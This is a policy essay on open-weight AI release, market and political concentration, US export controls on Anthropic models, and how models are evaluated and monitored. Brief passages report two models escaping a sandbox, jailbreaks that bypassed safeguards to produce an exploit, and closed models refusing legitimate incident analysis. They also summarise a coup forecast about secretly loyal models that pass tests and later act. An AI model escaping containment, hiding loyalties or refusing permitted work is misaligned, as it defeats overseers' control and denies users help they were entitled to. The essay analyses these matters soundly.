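# Open Release of Frontier AI Models and the Design of International Evaluation and Monitoring

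## Open weights, closed models and what release makes irreversible

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama are families of open-weight models. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay with the developer, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chatbot or a paid interface for programmers. Both sides of the debate over open release start from the fact that anyone who has a model's weights can use it without going through the developer. Many people who favour open release say that the alternative leaves a very important technology with a few companies or states. Critics answer that a published model also reaches criminals and hostile governments, and that nobody can take it back.

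### What weights are and what their holder can do

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers in those multiplications. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over trillions of words, until the predictions are good, and almost everything the model can do is encoded in the final weights. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has roughly three trillion.

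A model is a very big file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with making it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Running one takes powerful hardware, though less than the price of training might suggest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the whole model running on two Apple Mac Studios, desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone without such machines can rent some or pay a company that hosts the model. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out.

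Someone who holds a model's weights can run it with no connection to its developer, who then can't see the prompts or the responses. The holder can also examine the values inside the network as it runs, test the model as often as they like, and copy the weights and pass them on.

People who have a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on extra data to suit it to a task or alter its behaviour. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a fraudster might use the same method to make that model write convincing scams.

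Fine-tuning differs from distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so developers can copy some of a closed model's ability through its paid service, for a fraction of what that ability cost to develop. This matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability at the time.

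Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes an episode from July 2026 that involved most of these freedoms. Two OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because the safety measures treated analyzing an attack as if it were launching one. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a compressed version that Nvidia had made and republished. Z.ai did not have to approve Nvidia's changes or Hugging Face's purpose.

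### Open weights, open source and paid access

Most downloadable models are not open source, though people often call them that. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can study how the developer made them and try to reproduce them. Strong models rarely come with all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard open-source definition requires.

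Licences also differ. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, including resale. Moonshot and Meta attach conditions. Lambert explains that a company selling access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement once it passes a $20 million threshold. Such terms are contracts, and courts have tested few of them. They can influence a business with lawyers and assets, but they create no technical barrier for someone who has the weights and is willing to risk a lawsuit.

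Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. A developer may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it inside an app, or sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the weights never leave the developer's machines, and the developer can see the training data, refuse the job or end the arrangement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a model as open if its weights are available, regardless of what else the developer publishes. That is the right criterion here because developers lose control of a model when they release its weights.

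### Safeguards in the service and safeguards in the weights

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Some safeguards belong to the service around the model. Developers of closed models run filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones. They also watch accounts for patterns of misuse, check who their customers are, ban people who break the rules, and can repair or withdraw the model. Other safeguards are in the weights. The most common is the trained refusal, which developers produce by rewarding the model during training for declining requests such as one for help with a weapon. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it did this with hacking data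 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Publishing the weights removes the whole first group for anyone who runs a private copy. The developer can publish a filter along with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch it off. Hosting companies can filter and monitor their own customers, and this helps because many people will never set up a trillion-parameter model themselves. But a customer turned away by one host can try another, or rent bare machines to run the model themselves.

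The second group of safeguards is released with the weights, but users can remove it. Fine-tuning can undo a trained refusal, sometimes accidentally, when someone retrains a model for a harmless purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that a user with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both is needed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason.

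Closed models are not safe either, because people can get around their trained refusals with cleverly worded requests known as jailbreaks. But each attempt passes through the developer's computers, so the developer has some chance of noticing it and fixing the weakness for every user.

### When someone finds the danger after launch

The difference is clearest when a problem is found after release. Suppose a researcher discovers, a month after launch, that a model has a seriously dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed.

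If the model is closed, the developer can block that kind of request the same day, search its logs for customers who have already made it, close their accounts, and restore an earlier version of the model if the block fails. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The rollback ended users' exposure to the updated version but could not undo anything they had already done with its answers.

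With a downloaded model there is no equivalent step. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 29 October the research group Epoch AI reported that the model could take security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, and work backwards from them to one-click attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. By then the weights had been public for two to three months. Z.ai could publish a tamer successor, but it had no means of altering the copies on other people's disks, or of finding out who had them. What remained was defence at the other end, such as getting browser updates to users faster. (Closed models score higher still on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, so the case does not show that GLM-5.3 gave attackers something unavailable elsewhere. It shows what a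 developer can do about a discovery once the weights are out, which is very little.)

Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service, then released its weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, the day they came out. During those twelve days Moonshot could have withdrawn the model in response to any bad news, but once the weights were out it could no longer withdraw the same model.

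Although release is irreversible, hosting sites can still delete a model's page. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored. Closed weights can also be stolen, which would give the thief everything a downloader of open weights has, but no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Permanence is also part of what users of open models want, because a company that builds on a downloaded model need not fear that the developer will raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut off its country.

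Still, a developer that keeps a model closed can release its weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. The released model also keeps every ability it had, so the arrival of newer models does not in itself make it less dangerous. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but a weaker reason never to release it, because delay also has drawbacks. Some of these, such as a dominant position that rivals can no longer challenge, may be just as hard to reverse.

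### Evaluation, monitoring and verification

Proposals for managing open release rely on three kinds of checking that people often confuse. One is evaluation, the systematic testing of what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. Epoch AI's work on Firefox was an evaluation carried out after release. For an open-weight model, only tests done before release can still change the decision, and they have to cover more than tests of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues note that testers must account for what the model could do after someone fine-tunes it and removes its safeguards.

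Monitoring is the continuing observation of chips, training runs, hosting services, model use and incidents. The developer of a closed model can do much of this by reading its own traffic. Observers of open-weight models get only fragments of this information. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues checked, but download counts don't record what people did with the model afterwards.

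Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Meta states that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework, which is an evaluation result. If two governments had agreed not to permit the release of models above such a threshold, each would use verification to find out whether the other had complied. Verification could draw on test results and monitoring data, but it would have to work even when one side had something to hide.

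### Who releases what in December 2026

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models, which are American, by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the two groups using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Other Chinese developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also publish weights, as does Mistral in France.

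American companies have returned to open release, but mostly not with their best models. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October but wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and its score of 323 is the highest of any American open-weight model. OpenAI and Google also offer some open-weight models but keep their flagships closed.

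How close open models are to closed ones depends a lot on the task. In results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's private set of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released in any form.

Models with near-frontier ability are already on public download sites, and more will follow. Each release works against the concentration of power, meaning control by a few companies, governments or people over advanced AI or what it makes possible. The same release can add to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, because a university, a start-up and a criminal gang can all download the same file. This raises the question of whether open release can spread control over AI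 without also spreading dangerous capabilities.

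## Three kinds of concentration: markets, access and political power

People who argue for open release often use "concentration" for several things at once. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 and 235 companies signed, warns that relying on a few closed models weakens competition, creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology with a few providers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Weak competition is a market problem, and economists have a standard way to measure it. A single point of failure is an access problem, because customers can lose a model through someone else's decision or mistake. Some people who worry about control by a few also fear that a small group could use AI to seize political power. Evidence of one of these problems is not necessarily evidence of the others.

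### Few sellers of models, cloud computing and chips

Market concentration means that a few sellers account for most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four companies sell access to AI models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If one company had 70% and the other three had 10% each, the index would be 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to large shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 for the first market and 1.9 for the second. Under their 2023 merger guidelines,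 US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

A common claim is that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites this figure as a reason to invest in open-weight models. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops them. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm with a different interest: Dataconomy describes it as a major investor in Anthropic. Aigazine, a trade website, gives the shares as 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI, 21% for Google and 8% for Meta. The index for these shares is about 2,840, equivalent to three and a half equal sellers.

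A survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, ranks OpenAI first, with about 56% of business spending on models. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey ranks one of its own investments first. One survey measures usage and the other measures spending, and I would not rely on either to say who is ahead. Both show a concentrated market, since a 56% share alone adds 3,136 to the index. But the 88% figure covers less than people sometimes assume. It leaves out consumers and every country except the United States, and a count of API use can miss businesses that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

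Cloud computing is less concentrated. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports estimates by Synergy, a market research firm, that Amazon has 28% of world spending, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%. (The article also puts their combined share at 67%, but these figures add up to 63%.) The three shares contribute 1,409 to the index, and the rest of the market adds little if many small companies share it. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's third-quarter share was three points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's three points lower, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. These estimates cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the machines that run AI.

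The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than either. Analysts in 2024 and 2025 commonly put Nvidia's share of sales at 80% or more, which alone would make the index at least 6,400. The share is lower if the count includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. But most of Nvidia's rivals, like Nvidia itself, depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

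Nvidia and Amazon both signed the Microsoft letter, so three companies that lead the markets for chips and cloud computing were objecting to concentration in the market for models. More open-weight releases would probably bring them more customers. This interest doesn't make their objection wrong, but the chip and cloud markets deserve the same scrutiny.

### Who can cut users off

A company controls access to a model if it can cut users off or limit what they do with it. This doesn't require a large market share, because even a small provider can shut out its own customers. Market share affects how easily those customers can find a replacement.

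Sometimes the company itself uses this control. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that let the company silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make, and wants a publicly supported research commons to compete with the big laboratories.

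A government can also use a company's control over access, as the United States did in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both in a letter to Anthropic.

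The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

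The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reports that all of them could do it. The company had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the order withheld very little from attackers, who could have used any of those eight models instead.

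Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes and sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the new order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

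Customers abroad lost access regardless of the reason. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Security teams in other allied countries also lost access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

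The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", all American, to use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also readmitted those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use, to search actively for security problems and fix them, and to contribute to standards for later models. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

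The suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it is better evidence that this power exists than that it does lasting damage. Its legal basis was new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, but the June order treated remote access to a model as an export. If the department has that authority, it could use it against other American AI services.

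Competition gave customers some protection, because they could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model. But on the day Lutnick readmitted the trusted partners, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially release its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, only to a small group. Being able to switch suppliers offers little protection when one government has authority over all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls access a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, and notes that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. China has also drafted export rules. Such restrictions have less effect on users who have already downloaded a model's weights.

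The same control is useful when a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected because officials had acted without one.

### Political and military power

Taking over a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The report describes three ways this could happen.

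- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader personally. The replacement could begin as an ordinary effort to save money or act faster. Once it has gone far enough, the leader no longer needs human supporters to stage a coup.

- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project has a model trained to serve that person while behaving normally in tests. An army might check its new autonomous robots, find nothing wrong and deploy them, only for them to carry out a coup later. The army's own purchases would have supplied the force.

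- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. They use it to gain power step by step, before others have anything comparable to defend themselves with.

Each route depends on a different kind of control. Open loyalty requires authority over an army or a bureaucracy, and a leader could buy the AI on a competitive market. Secret loyalty requires control over training, and is more dangerous if many institutions buy the same model. Exclusive access requires a large lead over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose different remedies, including audits for hidden loyalties, limits on how governments use AI, shared access to the strongest systems, and buying AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers.

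No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and current AI cannot run an army or a ministry without people. The argument is a forecast, and it could fail if armed forces refuse to give AI command of weapons, if courts and legislatures step in while they still have people to enforce their decisions, or if rivals with similar AI resist. I am most convinced by the claim that people could no longer block a coup by refusing to take part, because it requires no new motive, only that a leader who would have attempted a coup anyway needs fewer people.

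The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved a related check, a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses. The government responded by stopping its use of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Chatham House reports that a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. If every supplier has to drop such limits to win government work, this check disappears, however many suppliers there are. Still, a private company is an odd place to put a limit on surveillance, since voters cannot remove its managers.

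### One kind of concentration without the others

Five rival AI laboratories could each hold 20% of the market for models, with customers able to switch easily between them, and still all buy their chips from one company. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would then be 2,000 for models and 10,000 for chips. The chip maker could raise every laboratory's costs or serve one laboratory first, and its government could restrict all five with a single export rule.

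A monopoly can also leave users with fairly secure access. If one company makes every sale but must by law serve all customers on equal terms, as some countries require of water or electricity suppliers, the index is at its maximum but the company has little freedom to cut anyone off. Customers may pay too much, which is a problem for competition authorities, but their access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

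Political power can be even harder to see in market figures. Mythos 5 was available to selected American organisations for several days in June while the public could not use even Fable, its restricted version. Chatham House also cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The public at least knew about Mythos, but a government could train or commission a stronger model in secret while a dozen companies competed to sell weaker ones. The index would not change, because it measures only sales. To find such a model, outsiders would need information about chips and training runs.

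## The argument that open release spreads power

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and politicians in Washington began talking about cracking down on Chinese AI. Eight days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mozilla, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Others signed later, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270 signatories.

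The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They expect open weights to increase competition because start-ups and universities can build on a strong model without training one, and hosts, chip makers and application developers can compete too. Customers who hold the weights can change suppliers and keep what they have built on the model. A technology with many operators has no single point of failure, and outsiders can examine a published model and find its weaknesses. The signatories also expect open models to help defenders against cyberattacks more than a ban would, but this claim about risk needs its own evidence. They admit that nobody can recall a model after release.

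The signatories never set the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. People other than the developer can run the released model.
2. The model is good enough to replace a closed one that is too expensive or that its developer withholds.
3. Developers will go on releasing models that good.
4. Users who switch end up less dependent, and have not just exchanged one supplier's control for another's.

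The argument holds even if few people run the open model themselves, because customers who stay with a closed model also gain from having an alternative. Hypothetically, a closed model might do work worth $100 to a business, while an open model does work worth $80 and a host charges $10 to run it. The open model would leave the business $70 better off, so the closed developer could charge at most $30 and keep the customer. Without the open model, it could charge up to $100. The limit rises as the gap in quality widens. If the next closed model is worth $200 and the open one is still worth $80, the closed developer can charge up to $130.

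### Who can run Kimi K3

The main obstacle to running Kimi K3 is memory. Accelerators, the chips that run large models, work efficiently only on weights in their own fast memory, and K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The memory they take up is:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3's weights need 2.8 terabytes (TB) of memory at 8 bits each. Moonshot AI trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, which halves this to 1.4 TB (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Many data centres use accelerators with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

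| Version of the weights | Size | 80 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 2.8 TB | 35 |
| 4 bits per weight | 1.4 TB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 20 |

The published size comes from Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It is larger than the simple 4-bit figure because the number format adds a scaling factor for each block of 32 weights, and because some parts of the model are presumably stored at higher precision. All three figures cover only the weights, and the text the model is processing takes additional memory.

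K3 needs much less computation than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it is divided into blocks called experts and uses only some of them for each token, or fragment of text. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, with 16 used for each token, and gives 104 billion as the number of weights in use, under 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory.

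Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, because linking many of them with fast connections makes the model more efficient to run, but the minimum is far lower. The chip maker AMD calculates that K3 fits on one server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, with more than a quarter of the memory still free even when a million tokens of text are loaded. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from an open-source project that makes software for running models, includes a set-up with two servers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Servers like these cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, which a university, a ministry or a mid-sized company could afford but almost no household could. Smaller models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, need far less hardware.

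Besides the expense, companies using open models often need more technical expertise and have to rent chips from cloud providers (Fortune, 2026). Analysts quoted in Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* expect few customers to run K3 on their own machines. Most users will therefore rely on a host, and what they gain from open release depends on whether hosts compete.

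Willison counted seven hosts on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. One day is too short to show whether hosts will undercut each other, but Moonshot's licence also discourages them from doing so. All but the smallest hosts need a separate agreement with the company, and Reuters' sources said in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3. In the invented example, a host with costs of $10 that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge $14.29 to break even. The most the closed developer can charge then rises from $30 to $34.29, so most of the competitive pressure remains.

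The legal effect of that agreement may be larger. Under Moonshot's earlier licences, a host could download a model and sell access to it without dealing with the company. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited in the newsletter Interconnected, doubts that courts would let the US government prohibit this, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much easier to block. The Commerce Department can forbid transactions with companies from rival states, and sanctions would make the contract illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. A company that runs K3 for its own use needs no contract, so this risk falls mainly on people who cannot afford a server.

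### Good enough for what?

Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though the gap varies by task. K3's model card lists scores of 67.5 for K3, 70.0 for Fable and 73.0 for Sol on DeepSWE, a programming test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, just behind Sol at 44.5 and well behind Fable at 53.3. K3 came first on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, with 42 against 39 for Sol and 35 for Fable. Its lead over Fable is doubtful because Fable "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which apparently means the service downgraded its answers.

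Businesses' use of open models is better evidence about ordinary work. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises its case studies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot. As the signatories predicted, an open model helped a smaller company compete with leading laboratories, since Anthropic and OpenAI also sell programming tools.

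Open models may not be able to substitute for closed ones on very long tasks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored less than a fifth of what Claude Fable 5.2 did in Amazon's private test. Comparisons between public models can also understate the gap, because the leading laboratories hold some models back.

Whether a gap matters depends on what the user needs. A customer support desk needs a model that meets a certain standard, and one that is good enough today will still be good enough next year. An army or an intelligence agency needs a model that is better than its opponent's, or at least close, so an open model can improve every month and still be too weak. The signatories mostly have the first kind of user in mind. They recommend cheap specialised models for everyday work and frontier models for the hardest problems. That would leave the hardest problems to the companies that own the frontier models.

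### Will developers keep releasing their models?

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model needs a reason to give it away, and Interconnected describes Moonshot's. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so Moonshot published the weights of later ones, which programmers gradually adopted. Moonshot also lacks the chips to serve everyone and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Open weights let other hosts meet the remaining demand. Nvidia has a simpler motive for supporting open release, since every copy of a model needs chips. China's State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

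Some of these reasons weaken as a developer succeeds. A famous company needs less publicity, and one with plenty of chips can serve its own customers. Moonshot is also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and its investors will want revenue. Its licence terms have already tightened. The K2 licence of July 2025 only required very large businesses to display the model's name, while K3's requires large hosts to negotiate.

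Other developers have gone further and kept their best models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights, and had earlier offered its most advanced Qwen only through its own cloud. Meta signed the July letter but keeps Muse Wonder closed. Governments could also restrict access. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

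Even so, releases have continued. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's flagship, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. The record since July supports a modest version of the premise: some developer will probably keep releasing strong models, but no particular developer can be relied on to do so, and many will hold back their best ones.

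If releases stopped tomorrow, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, and Airbnb's assistant would still answer guests. But closed models would keep improving while the open ones did not, so users would gradually lose the benefit of competition. In the invented example, this gap lets the closed developer raise its price from $30 to $130. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier", because a few developers and the governments with authority over them decide whether releases continue.

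### Chinese weights in American products

The House committees think American companies are trading one dependence for a worse one. In a seven-month investigation, they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and received classified briefings. Both chairmen are Republicans, and they present the three companies as illustrations rather than a representative sample.

The committees found that companies across the American economy use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public site over the previous year. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. (Amazon's Ergo came out after the report.)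 The committees conclude that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the security risks are growing.

The chairmen mainly compare Chinese AI models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees expect a similar expense for AI models if companies let them become established.

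The case studies fit this comparison badly. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Airbnb's Qwen models run on servers in the United States, and neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch them off. American customers of Claude Fable 5 did not have that protection in June 2026. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. The company has an interest in sounding flexible, but even six months of engineering is a smaller problem than replacing equipment on thousands of radio masts.

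Owning a copy of a model still leaves other forms of dependence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing does anything. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes one mechanism, in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models and the improvements attract more users. Customers who have built their products around Qwen will probably want the next version. If Alibaba sells that version only through its cloud, they can keep an ageing model, pay Alibaba, or do the work of switching. That gives Alibaba some power over them, although much less than a supplier has when it can end the service overnight.

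A developer can also influence users through the behaviour it trains into the weights. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Whether or not anyone intended the flaw, a company could copy it into its products without noticing. The chairmen argue most convincingly that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can download, adapt and rename it. Cursor's users learned that Composer 2 came from a Moonshot model only after an outside developer identified it.

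That discovery also bears on the signatories' claim about outside scrutiny. Outside testers can examine published weights freely, but they usually cannot see the training data, and the committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in behaviour. The signatories are right that openness helps, since outsiders can inspect a closed model even less. But they offer little reason to think it helps enough to find a deliberately hidden flaw.

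The committees do not want to end open release. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says that one aim of the investigation was to evaluate whether American strategy spares companies a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees recommend an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, with narrow exceptions. The letter's signatories would welcome the open-weight initiative. But unless American developers release open models to replace the Chinese ones, restrictions on Chinese models would remove much of the competition that the letter praises.

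### Markets for models and for chips

The best-known argument that openness does not spread economic power is in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They grant that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend AI, but argue that building and running large models also takes data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, most of which a few large companies control. A free model can even strengthen those companies, because outsiders improve it at their own expense, in forms that fit the companies' products, and then rent the companies' machines to run it.

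Kimi K3 supports much of this. Outsiders need at least one expensive server to run it, and the companies negotiating to host it were Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest cloud providers. The signatories implicitly accept part of the point, since they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which these groups would not need if free weights were enough.

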